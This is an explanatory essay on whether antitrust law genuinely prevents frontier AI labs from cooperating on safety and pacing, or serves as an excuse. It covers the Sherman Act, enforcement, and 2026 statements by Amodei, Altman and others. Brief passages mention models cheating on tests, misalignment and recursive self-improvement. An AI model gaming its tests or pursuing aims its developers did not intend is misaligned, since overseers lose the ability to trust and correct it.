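# Does antitrust law stop AI companies from cooperating on safety, or is it an excuse?

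## The dispute and the competition law behind it

Antitrust law, which most countries outside the United States call competition law, limits agreements between rival companies, such as agreements to fix prices. It became part of the argument over AI safety in 2026, when leaders of the companies that build the most capable AI models (frontier developers, or labs, such as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI) said it restricts how far they can cooperate to make the technology safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed that developers in democratic countries set common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and warned that some of this coordination is "legally challenging" and will need government support.

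Critics answer that antitrust law is not holding the companies back. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said that in his personal opinion "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulation (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse".

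Antitrust lawyers tend to make a milder complaint than Hanley and Rao's. Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for collective safety work than the talk of a waiver suggests. Most of the experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but saw some value in guidance from the agencies. This milder complaint is compatible with sincerity, since a company's lawyers can really worry about conduct that a court would eventually allow.

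### What rival labs might do together

Safety coordination means any joint action by rival developers meant to reduce harm from AI, and it covers a wide range of conduct.

Sharing information about threats is at one end of the range of cooperation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun sharing information about "adversarial distillation", in which an outsider uses a model's answers to build an imitation of it. They share it through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit they set up with Microsoft in 2023. According to press reports cited by the International Center for Law & Economics, they remained unsure how much they could lawfully tell one another.

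Labs can also test models jointly, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025 with models that each had already released to the public. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) presents this exercise as a demonstration that such work is possible. Labs could go a little further by adopting common standards, such as the same test of whether a model gives useful help to someone building a biological weapon, and the same score above which the model needs extra safeguards.

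Rivals could also agree to limit their pace by promising one another that none of them will train or release a model beyond some level of capability until outside evaluators have confirmed that its safeguards work. Amodei distinguishes this from a halt, because training and technical progress would continue, only more slowly. The legal risk is much greater than for shared threat reports, mainly because an agreed limit takes away each company's freedom to decide what it builds and when.

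### Section 1 and the need for an agreement

The central provision is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which outlaws "every contract, combination, or conspiracy in restraint of trade" and makes a violation a felony. The statute, as reproduced in FindLaw's *Trusts, etc., in restraint of trade illegal; penalty*, sets a maximum fine of $100 million for a corporation and a maximum prison term of ten years for an individual. In practice, prosecutors reserve criminal charges for plain cartels.

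Courts don't apply those words literally. A bakery that contracts to buy all of a mill's flour restrains trade in a sense, because other bakeries can no longer buy that flour. FindLaw's *Executive Summary Of The Antitrust Laws* explains that a literal reading would void practically every commercial arrangement, and that the Supreme Court limited the Act to unreasonable restraints as early as 1911. The FTC's guide to the antitrust laws gives the example of two people who form a partnership. They stop competing with each other, but that restraint may be reasonable and therefore lawful.

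Section 1 also requires an agreement between separate parties. Lawyers call this "concerted" activity, and King & Spalding's *Sherman Act Section 1 Fundamentals* contrasts it with a firm's unilateral acts, which other statutes govern, chiefly the ban on monopolization. A lab can delay its own model, publish its safety research or let inspectors into its offices without agreeing to anything with a rival. In the fall of 2026, for example, Anthropic committed on its own to give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, a decision Section 1 does not cover. It had begun working with them by November, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

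Parallel conduct falls outside Section 1 for the same reason. Suppose a gas station raises its price by ten cents, and the owner of the station across the road sees the sign and does the same. Drivers pay more, just as they would if the owners had agreed on the price, but the owners have broken no law because each made his own decision. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just parallel conduct and a bare assertion of conspiracy. So if OpenAI holds back a model after watching Anthropic hold one back, that sequence alone doesn't prove that they agreed to do so.

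Competitors can have an agreement without signing anything. Courts can infer one from circumstances, such as when competitors have been in contact and each then does something that would make little business sense unless the others did it too. A pending case tests the limits of that reasoning. On September 18, 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California, alleging an agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. The complaint cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses, as Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. It relies on executives' public remarks and press reports, and describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The companies can reply that several executives who favor the same policy have not thereby made a deal. Their defense is harder because OpenAI's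 policy chief had confirmed several weeks of work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, though working together on safety is not the same as agreeing to slow down.

A promise that looks unilateral can also become an agreement once a company carries it out. In what is known as the Assist Clause, OpenAI's charter commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting this project" if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Felstead points out that a commitment merely to stop competing might count as OpenAI's own decision. But the other developer would presumably have to consent to assistance, and OpenAI says it would work out the details case by case. The two competitors would then have an arrangement under which one stops competing with the other.

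Because Section 1 requires an agreement, developers have a good deal of freedom to act alone, but Amodei's proposal depends on their acting together. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic's view that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" and do little else. If that is right, only a joint pause would achieve much, and Section 1 applies to it.

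### How courts judge an agreement

Courts have two main ways of deciding whether an agreement is unreasonable.

The per se rule is the harsher of the two. Suppose the only two bakeries in a town agree to charge five dollars a loaf. A court will not listen to evidence that five dollars is a fair price, or that one bakery would otherwise have closed. Proving the agreement is enough to show that the bakeries broke the law, though a private plaintiff must also show his own loss. Judges apply this rule to a few kinds of agreement that long experience has shown almost always harm customers. These include agreements to fix prices, rig bids, divide up a market or limit output. If the two bakeries agreed to bake half as much bread, for example, the price would rise even if they never discussed it.

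Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason. Say the same two bakeries buy a machine together to test their flour for contamination. They are competitors who have made an agreement, but each still decides what to bake and what to charge. A court would look at what the business was like before and after the agreement, why the parties made it and how it affected competition. In *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the Supreme Court described a sequence that judges now commonly follow. The plaintiff first has to show a substantial harm to competition in the relevant market. If the plaintiff does, the defendants have to show some benefit to competition, such as a better product or a lower cost. The plaintiff can then try to prove that the defendants could have achieved the same benefit by less restrictive means.

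A complaint about the flour machine would probably fail at the first step. It might get past that step if the bakers used their meetings about the machine to compare next month's prices, which is why antitrust lawyers care so much about what else competitors discuss when they meet for a good purpose.

Only benefits to competition count, which makes it difficult to defend an agreement on safety grounds. The leading case is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). An association of engineers had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that price competition would produce cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided in favor of competition, and that an industry could not exempt itself by arguing that competition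 in its trade was bad for the public.

The distinction is subtle for AI companies. Two labs that test each other's models can argue that customers get a more reliable product, which is an ordinary benefit under the rule of reason. If they instead agree to slow down because racing is dangerous, their argument is much closer to the engineers'. Specialists disagree about how much cooperation on safety the engineers' case allows. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce collection thought that ordinary rule-of-reason analysis can handle legitimate cooperation. Another objected to weighing lost competition against safety at all, because the case arguably rules that out and the agencies lack the expertise to do it.

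Even where the rule of reason plainly applies, a company can't get a quick answer, because the outcome depends on the details of each arrangement. An article in Just Security argues that slow legal review can deter technical staff who have found a risk that also affects a competitor's models. Felstead argues more broadly that perceived legal danger alone can stop cautious companies from cooperating, even on projects that would survive a challenge. This is plausible but hard to check from outside, because projects that a company's lawyers discouraged leave few public traces.

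### Who can bring a case

Four kinds of plaintiff could sue a company over a joint project. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division can bring civil suits, and only it can bring federal criminal charges. The FTC can bring civil cases over the same conduct under its own statute. The Congressional Research Service's *General Overview of United States Antitrust Law* (2001) lists both agencies, along with private persons who allege an economic injury. State attorneys general can also sue in federal court on behalf of their residents, and most can use a state antitrust law too.

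Private plaintiffs are usually customers and sometimes competitors. They can sue without an official's permission and without waiting for a government agency to act. If they win, they recover three times their proven loss, a right that Justia's *Antitrust Law Cases Outline* traces to the Clayton Act, the companion statute to the Sherman Act. The four consumers who sued over the alleged slowdown filed three days after the FTC's chairman voiced his suspicions of the exemption request.

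Each of these parties decides for itself, so a promise from one gives little protection against the others. If several labs describe a joint testing plan to the Justice Department, they can ask for a business review letter, in which the Department states whether it would challenge the plan. A favorable reply covers only the Department's present intentions. The FTC could still take a different view, and customers could file a class action. State attorneys general, as Felstead notes, are not bound by federal enforcement discretion, and some of them belong to the party out of power in Washington. The Department might also change its mind under a new administration, or if it learns that the labs did more than they had described.

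Only Congress could close all of these routes, and it would have to override state antitrust law as well as federal. This helps explain why companies might want a statutory exemption even though a letter is much easier to get, but it does not settle whether they need the exemption. Ferguson's suspicion does not itself make any form of cooperation illegal, because the courts ultimately decide what Section 1 forbids.

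### Where the worry about AI came from

The idea that antitrust law might hinder AI safety predates the 2026 dispute. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), which grew out of an April 2019 workshop, was an early report to raise it. Its 59 authors included academics and staff of OpenAI and Google. The report is about verifiable claims, which are statements about an AI system or its developer that outsiders can check against evidence. One question it was meant to help answer was how a developer could know that its competitors were following good practice and not cutting corners to get ahead. Answering this would require competitors to deal with one another, so the report includes a short appendix on antitrust.

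The 2020 appendix covers the per se rule, the rule of reason and the engineers' case. In it, Brundage and colleagues warned that courts have consistently rejected defenses based on safety, but said that none of this makes collaboration between competitors unlawful in general. They argued that, with the right procedures, joint work between labs could serve consumers and build trust within the industry. They also cautioned against letting a good cause provide cover for practices that harm consumers. They listed "reducing the pace of progress" among the harmful side effects that a court or agency would have to weigh. Slowing progress is the purpose of the pacing agreements that Amodei proposed six years later.

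Hua and Belfield (2021) later gave the subject a much fuller treatment in *AI & Antitrust*, published in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*. They went through fourteen proposed forms of cooperation between AI companies, explaining what concerns each might raise and how to reduce them. Shin-Shin Hua was a practicing antitrust attorney, and Haydn Belfield had been a lead author on the 2020 report. Some of the fourteen forms were everyday matters, such as exchanging information and setting standards. Others were plans for a distant future, including OpenAI's Assist Clause and the Windfall Clause, a proposal for AI companies to share out any enormous profits.

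Hua and Belfield wrote mainly about the European Union and its counterpart to Section 1, Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 101(1) applies to foreign companies that do business in the EU, and breaches can bring fines of up to 10 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. They thought legal uncertainty could deter companies from cooperating even if no regulator opened an investigation, an argument Felstead and others make today. But Hua and Belfield also concluded that most of the tension was manageable, and that cooperation "structured carefully" should not raise serious competition concerns.

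Both sides can find support in this early work. Researchers, some of them at OpenAI, published the legal worry when far less money was at stake, so it is hard to argue that the labs invented it in 2026. But the same researchers thought that careful design would deal with much of the problem. Hua and Belfield deliberately did not study the companies' incentives to cooperate, or how likely the companies were to do so if the law allowed it.

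## How to tell a real constraint from an excuse

A chief executive who says that antitrust law keeps her company from cooperating on safety is making two claims: that the legal risk is serious, and that she would cooperate if the law let her. Disproving one doesn't disprove the other. A company may have commercial reasons to avoid cooperation and still face a real legal risk. If a project turns out to be lawful, the executive may still have sincerely believed that it wasn't.

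### Sincerity and accuracy

Sincerity depends on the speaker's motives, and accuracy depends on the size of the actual legal risk. That risk depends on how likely someone is to sue, how likely the company is to lose, what a loss would cost, and the expense of defending a case it wins. The consumers' lawsuit of September 2026 shows that plaintiffs can appear quickly, but a newly filed complaint is poor evidence about who will win. A claim can be sincere or insincere, and accurate or inaccurate, which gives four cases.

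A company's fear of antitrust law may be justified. Suppose its researchers want to agree with a rival on a ceiling for model capabilities, but the company drops the idea because its lawyers advise that a court would probably condemn the agreement. Guidance from the antitrust agencies would do little to help, because accurate guidance would confirm the lawyers' advice. The company would need the law to change or the government to set the ceiling itself.

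A company may also be sincere but have overcautious lawyers, who are likely to be blamed for approving a project that ends in court but seldom for blocking a harmless one. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce collection conceded that the lack of an exemption "risks chilling procompetitive conduct due to fear of legal risk", but still opposed an exemption. Another suggested that the agencies give "prompt (!)" answers to companies that ask for their view of a plan. That would suit a company in this position, which mainly needs to learn what it may already do.

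An insincere company with a real legal problem is harder to spot. Suppose a lab doesn't want to slow down because it expects to win the race. The law happens to forbid the agreement its critics want, and its chief executive cites the law because that sounds better than citing revenue. Everything she says about antitrust is true, so a journalist who checks her statement with a law professor will learn that the legal risk is real but still won't know why the company refuses to slow down.

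Finally, antitrust law is purely an excuse when a company turns down a plainly lawful project for commercial reasons but blames the law.

The word "ruse", which Hanley and Rao applied to the exemption request, can cover two suspicions. One is that companies cite the law to avoid cooperating. The other is that they do want to cooperate, but at their customers' expense. A contributor to the Chamber's collection raised the second suspicion, warning of industries that set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". For example, large labs might agree on a safety test too expensive for any start-up to pass. Companies with such a plan would really want the exemption but would misrepresent its purpose.

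### If the legal risk vanished tomorrow

Outsiders can't observe motives directly, so it is more practical to ask about conduct. If Congress unambiguously removed all antitrust liability for cooperation on safety today, what would the companies do differently over the next year? The money at stake, the rivalry and the distrust between them would stay the same.

One way to tell whether antitrust law is a real constraint is to ask what AI companies would do if it no longer applied to safety cooperation. If they would begin substantial cooperation that they now refuse, the law is a binding constraint. If they would share somewhat fuller reports, somewhat sooner and with fewer lawyers involved, but still not take on the larger projects, it is a lesser deterrent. If they would carry on exactly as before, the law was not stopping them, and a leader who blamed it while knowing this was offering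 a pretext. But a leader can honestly believe that only the law prevents an agreement, and discover once the law is gone that she doesn't trust her rivals to keep one.

The imaginary statute removes both the risk of a lawsuit and the fear of one. Antitrust could therefore be a binding constraint on a company with overcautious lawyers, even if a court would have allowed everything the company wanted to do.

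The answer may also depend on the kind of cooperation. Antitrust could be the main obstacle to an agreed limit on capabilities but have almost no effect on whether two labs test each other's models. More cooperation after the statute would vindicate the companies only if the new projects reduced harm from AI, because labs that wanted to shut out start-ups would also cooperate more.

### A method from development economics

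Nobody can run this experiment, but economists who advise poor countries have faced a similar problem. A country may have bad roads, weak schools, expensive credit and corrupt courts. These are all real problems, but the government can't fix them all at once. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) sets out a framework for finding the obstacle that holds growth back most, so that a government can start there.

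A shortage can be real without being the most binding constraint. Santos and Hani, in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, compare countries that expanded schooling after 1970. Ghana's schooling grew a great deal, but its income per head stagnated. Thailand made less progress in schooling than the other countries compared, yet its income boomed. Santos and Hani conclude that an analyst can judge a factor only relative to the others. The same goes for antitrust. A legal analysis can establish that a joint project is risky, but not that the risk is what keeps the labs from starting it.

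In *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice*, Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner (2008) turned the idea into a working method. They called their guide a "mindbook" because it suggests how to think about the problem rather than giving a fixed procedure. In *Diagnostics for Industrialisation*, Lippolis (2022) restates the method's logic as four conditions. An obstacle is probably binding if it is costly to the people who face it, if the outcome changes when the obstacle does, if people try to get around it, and if those least affected by it do best.

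The reasoning behind these conditions is Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Applied to antitrust and a piece of evidence *E*, it says:

$$\frac{P(\text{real} \mid E)}{P(\text{pretext} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{pretext})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{real})}{P(E \mid \text{pretext})}$$

The odds that the constraint is real, after seeing the evidence, equal the odds beforehand multiplied by how likely the evidence would be if the constraint were real, divided by how likely it would be if the constraint were a pretext. Suppose a legislator starts at even odds and then learns something four times as likely if the constraint is a pretext as if it is real. She should now think a pretext four times as probable as a real constraint. If the news was equally likely either way, she should stay at even odds, however striking it was. A test is therefore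 useful only if a real constraint and a pretext would lead to different results.

### Whether the legal risk is costly

Economists measure how much a constraint matters by its shadow price, which is how much better off someone would be if the constraint eased a little. For example, employers bid up wages when skilled workers are scarce, so a country where many graduates are out of work may be short of something other than skills.

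Antitrust risk has no market price, so any test of whether it is a real constraint has to be indirect. If it is, companies should be able to name projects that their lawyers delayed, narrowed or stopped. They should also be willing to accept conditions in return for legal protection, such as a government observer at their meetings or a duty to publish their agreements. If antitrust is an excuse, their complaints will probably stay general, and they will lose interest in protection once it comes with conditions.

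The size of the penalty is a poor substitute for this evidence. If a town fined people a million dollars for swimming in its lake in January, the fine would change almost nobody's behavior, because hardly anyone wants to swim there then. Likewise, the threat of treble damages doesn't hold a lab back if it never wanted the agreement.

If a lab can't name a project that its lawyers stopped, that is only weak evidence that antitrust is an excuse. Employees who expect the lawyers to refuse may never propose a project. Low spending on antitrust advice can also mislead, because a lab could spend very little by avoiding all joint work. A named project that the lawyers stopped is good evidence of a real constraint.

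### Whether loosening the law changes behavior

If antitrust law is holding the labs back, cooperation should increase when the law loosens and decrease when it tightens. The increase should come in the activities the new rule covers. A rule that protected the exchange of test results, for example, should lead to more of those exchanges, not just more joint statements. If the law is an excuse, the labs will go on as before even after it loosens, and their leaders may raise a new objection. Congress has given other industries safe harbors, so there is some history to examine.

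This test comes closest to the imaginary statute, but real reforms are messier. Many remove only part of the legal risk. A business review letter, for example, leaves customers free to sue, so if two labs get a favorable letter and still do nothing, the remaining risk may be what stopped them. The test can also err in the companies' favor. A frightening accident might prompt Congress to pass a safe harbor and, separately, persuade the labs to work together. Cooperation would then rise right after the reform, and an observer could easily credit the reform instead of the accident.

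Reactions to tighter enforcement are even harder to interpret. After a lawsuit based on public remarks, like the consumers' case, a prudent executive may stop talking about cooperation whether or not her company has stopped cooperating.

### Whether companies try to get around the obstacle

A factory owner who can't rely on the electricity grid buys a generator. The purchase is good evidence that power cuts are hurting him, because generators are expensive and he would otherwise have little use for one.

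Labs that want to cooperate but fear Section 1 can also work around it. They can send information to an independent body that keeps each company's secrets from the others. They can adopt a safeguard alone, publish it and hope that rivals copy it. They can ask for a business review letter, or have lawyers write strict rules for what people may discuss at meetings. If the constraint is real, labs should be spending money and staff time on such workarounds. A company that uses the law as a pretext has little reason to look for a workaround and some reason to avoid finding one.

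Lobbying for an exemption, perhaps the most obvious way to try to get around the law, fits both explanations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies approaching both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. (In business slang, a moat is whatever keeps competitors out.) A company that the law really held back would make this request. So would a company that wanted an excuse, since asking takes little effort and the company can say it is waiting for Congress, which may take years to answer. A company that hoped to shut out smaller rivals would ask as well. In terms of Bayes' theorem, the likelihood ratio is close to one, so the request alone should hardly change anyone's mind.

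The details of the request are more informative. A company that wants to cooperate on safety should be content with an exemption that doesn't cover prices and requires agency supervision, though cautious lawyers might ask for something broader at first. The company should also use whatever protection it already has while it waits for the exemption.

If labs haven't tried workarounds, that doesn't prove antitrust law is an excuse, because some workarounds are legally risky too. For example, courts can find an unlawful agreement between competitors who coordinate through a go-between. But if an independent body lets labs exchange test results safely, antitrust law is no longer a good explanation for the results they still keep to themselves.

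### Whether cooperation thrives where the law matters less

Development economists illustrate this test with camels and hippos. A visitor to a desert who sees many camels and no hippos can infer, without measuring rainfall, that water is scarce. Similarly, in an economy short of skilled workers, industries that need few of them should be doing better than the rest.

If antitrust law is the real constraint on AI developers, they should do plenty of joint safety work where the legal risk is low, and less as the risk rises. Joint work should be scarce even where it is plainly lawful if the law is a pretext.

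Legal risk and commercial cost tend to rise together. Sharing a report about hackers is fairly safe legally and costs a lab little, while agreeing to hold back a new model is legally dangerous and could cost it a fortune. Labs that cared only about money would share the reports and refuse the agreement, but so would labs that cared only about the law, so finding that pattern would do very little to show whether the law was the real constraint.

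The more useful cases are those where a safety measure creates antitrust risk or hurts a lab's business, but not both. For example, labs might agree never to sell a model that helps people design pathogens. They would lose almost no revenue, but the agreement would carry some legal risk because competitors would be agreeing on what to sell. If they refused and cited antitrust law, the explanation would be fairly credible. Publishing a safety technique may give away an advantage, but it requires no agreement with a rival, so a lab that keeps such techniques secret can't blame Section 1 of the Sherman Act.

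Comparing companies is less reliable. If fear of lawsuits were decisive, a small lab with few assets might be bolder about cooperating than Google, because it is a less attractive target for plaintiffs. But small labs also differ from Google in how much they need investors, how close they are to the lead and how much a delay would hurt them.

### When more than one obstacle stands in the way

All four tests work best when a single obstacle dominates. Lippolis reports an objection from the economists Philippe Aghion and Steven Durlauf that growth diagnostics can't handle a country that lacks both the supply of something and the demand for it. The labs could be in that position if they had neither legal permission for an agreement nor much desire for one. Removing the legal risk would then change nothing, which would look like proof that the law was only an excuse. But if the law stayed in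 place and the labs later wanted an agreement, it would still block them.

If labs fear a lawsuit and also cannot check whether their rivals are keeping a promise, solving either problem alone may achieve nothing, so each would look unimportant if tested by itself. Lippolis notes that another economist, Rodriguez, asked why a government must tackle one whole constraint at a time when it could halve two of them, and that the method's inventors often recommend working on several at once. For the labs, the corresponding experiment is to remove both the legal risk and the difficulty of checking, then ask how much of the change would have happened if the legal risk had remained.

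Cheston, Cunningham and colleagues reviewed more than a decade of these diagnoses in *Finance as the Binding Constraint to Growth* and found that a shortage of finance is often harder to disprove than to prove. Finance had often received more attention than it deserved, given how many other things a business needs. It is easy to make the same mistake with antitrust law, because almost any agreement between large rivals carries some legal risk, and anyone looking for a lawyer with concerns will probably find one.

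## What AI company leaders have said about antitrust

Anthropic raised antitrust law long before it proposed a slowdown. In June 2023, the company responded to a Commerce Department agency's request for comments on AI accountability by saying that regulators should issue guidance on which kinds of safety collaboration existing law permits.

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic's research institute published *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark about recursive self-improvement, the prospect of AI systems that design and build their own successors. They wrote that Anthropic expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Systems for verifying such a pause did not yet exist, and Anthropic promised to help build them.

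Favaro and Clark described the obstacles to a coordinated pause in fair detail but did not mention antitrust law. They wrote that several well-funded labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to confirm that the others had stopped. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and a lab that secretly continued could take the lead. Somebody would also have to decide what triggers a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

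Later that month, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* set out a long policy agenda that also left out antitrust. It called for compulsory outside testing of powerful models and a government power to block dangerous ones, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration. The omission makes sense there, because companies that obey the same regulation don't have to agree on anything with one another. It is harder to explain in the pause essay, since a joint pause is the sort of agreement most exposed to Section 1. Perhaps antitrust seemed a minor problem compared with checking on labs in other countries. Felstead argued at the end of June that antitrust law might prevent the pause altogether.

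OpenAI didn't take up the offer. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI had argued for a different approach the day before Anthropic's essay came out. The two companies moved closer in July, when both endorsed an open letter that 1,224 employees of frontier labs had signed, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026) and asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop them. An antitrust waiver might count as a governance tool, but so would a treaty or an inspection regime, so the endorsements are weak evidence of what either company thought of antitrust law.

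### The statements of September 2026

Most of the public statements about antitrust came within a few days in September. Earlier that week, according to a Bloomberg report based on anonymous sources, Altman told OpenAI employees that the company was considering slowing its most advanced work (relayed in Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). He reportedly said OpenAI could potentially coordinate with other labs, but that it was unclear whether all of them would agree.

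In an interview on Friday, September 11, the editor of the business magazine *Fortune* asked Altman why he didn't meet with Amodei, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind to come up with a plan. "I think that will happen," Altman said, but he declined to announce private discussions early. He added that the companies could not let egos or "incentives for profit" get in the way. Oreskovic noted that AI executives had previously suggested that a coordinated slowdown would need the government's consent to avoid breaking antitrust law, so the idea was already familiar when Amodei published his essay the next morning.

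*We Must Pace the Frontier* is a public essay with proposals for both companies and governments. Amodei laid out three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Developers in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible and they can verify compliance.

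Amodei raised antitrust in the second step, saying that "some forms of coordination that would be impactful for pacing" are legally challenging and need government support. He did not say that the law prevents safety cooperation in general.

He asked for a narrow waiver. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, describes its purpose as letting competitors discuss safety without the discussions themselves creating a legal problem. Governments would only have to permit the discussions, not take part in them. According to Stan, Amodei also thought government mediation would help.

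Other leaders answered within hours. Altman wrote that he agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Musk posted "Dario is right." Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, lists Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella among those who also agreed. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers use, had dissented two days earlier. We can't tell from Musk's post, or from Hassabis's agreement that the industry should slow down, whether either man shared Amodei's reading of antitrust law, because a person can favor a slowdown without holding a particular view of whether it is lawful.

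In a post on X on Monday, September 14, Altman welcomed the idea of a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but said OpenAI did not believe "we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before starting work. *Sam Altman says OpenAI won’t wait for Congress to slow down AI* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that, as part of this work, OpenAI now writes a safety case (an explicit argument that a project is safe enough to go ahead) before any training run that it expects to increase capability significantly. Altman also thought that shared industry standards for monitoring and for misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) would lead to better outcomes.

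On Tuesday Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver to coordinate with Anthropic and Google on safety, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He said their work together had been under way for several weeks. His statement went further than Altman's, which was only that OpenAI could begin without an exemption and left open whether it would need one later.

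The requests for legal protection got a hostile reception. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reported on September 13 that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, had already told the labs to slow down and stop asking for anything in return. The FTC chairman's criticism and the consumers' lawsuit followed within days.

By November Amodei was concentrating on legislation. In September he had proposed, as his second step, that companies coordinate, with government support for the legally difficult parts. In the follow-up essay he restated this step as democratic governments and industry working together "to govern the pace of AI". He then outlined a possible law with five principles, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. If Congress set that limit, the labs wouldn't have to negotiate one, and much of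 the antitrust problem would go away. One would expect this change from someone who really thought a private agreement was too risky, though it might also just reflect how badly Washington had received the request for a waiver.

### How specific the claims are

Amodei was more specific than Altman or Lehane because he connected the legal problem to limits on pace and suggested a remedy. But "some forms of coordination" could mean many things, and journalists have described the waiver differently. Stan says it would cover "certain safety conversations", while Constantin's September 15 article describes it as a way for companies to coordinate a slowdown without legal risk.

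Permission to discuss safety is quite different from permission to agree on limits. If engineers from two labs met to compare how their models had cheated on tests, a waiver for safety conversations would protect the meeting. If they also promised that neither lab would train a larger model before the spring, a waiver that covered only conversations would leave that promise open to antitrust challenge. Yet Amodei's second step includes a limit on progress. He may have seen protected conversations as a first stage, with some further permission to follow. Otherwise the waiver would have to be wider than the word "narrow" suggests.

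Law360 reported that AI companies were lobbying in Washington for a "broad" antitrust exemption, which adds to the uncertainty. It was describing the companies as a group, so the report doesn't prove that Amodei asked for one thing in public and another in private. Draft statutory language would settle the matter, because it would have to specify which conduct the exemption covered.

The request also concerned only American law. Constantin points out that the EU abolished individual exemptions from its competition rules in 2004, and that nobody had asked it for such clearance. The American labs sell their models in Europe, so a US waiver would leave part of their legal risk in place. A company about to sign a pacing agreement would need advice on this, so the fact that nobody had raised it suggests that the plans were at an early stage or that the executives were thinking mainly about American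 politics.

### Whether the statements cost anything

A statement is stronger evidence of sincerity when the speaker has given up something that an insincere person would rather keep. A builder loses nothing by saying he would start tomorrow if he had the permit, but there is more reason to believe him if he has already paid for the bricks.

Anthropic's June offer required little of it at the time, because it would take effect only when other labs paused and a system existed to check on them. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had filed confidential paperwork for an initial public offering (IPO) a week earlier, having recently passed OpenAI as the most valuable AI lab at $965 billion. Some observers wondered whether its warning about losing control of its technology was partly a way to stir up hype. That is possible, but the warning could either attract or deter investors, since it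 suggests both that the technology is powerful and that the company may have to hold some of it back.

Amodei has argued that pacing would hurt Anthropic's business. In an August post preserved by The Code, he wrote that Anthropic's preferred version of pacing would slow the very best models without constraining developers who were catching up. He said this "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs" and helps their challengers, including those that release open-weight models for others to download and run. He also pointed to Anthropic's record on regulation, such as its support for testing rules that are stricter for frontier models than for weaker ones.

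If the limits worked that way, a lagging company should welcome them, but Mistral, Europe's leading AI developer, did not. *Europe's AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026) reports that Mistral and others accused their American rivals of using safety concerns to entrench their dominance. Mistral has commercial reasons to oppose a slowdown, so its accusation is not neutral evidence, but it evidently did not expect the benefit Amodei described.

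Amodei also wrote, in the September essay, that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". His two claims can both be true, because an agreement among the leaders would protect each of them from the others while companies further behind kept gaining on all of them. A joint slowdown might therefore hurt Anthropic's business compared with racing ahead, but much less than slowing down alone would. That gives Anthropic a sincere reason to want legal permission, but it also gives antitrust officials a reason to look closely, because a cartel likewise spares its members from competing with one another.

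Critics have looked for sacrifices that Anthropic could make without anyone's permission. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. In his newsletter piece *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) writes that Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Section 1 can't explain that choice, because Anthropic could delay the IPO on its own. But it isn't obvious that a delay would make any model safer, and Anthropic might even find it easier to turn down revenue with more money in the bank.

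Amodei replied to the general charge in his November essay by saying that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decision in ways outsiders can't easily see.

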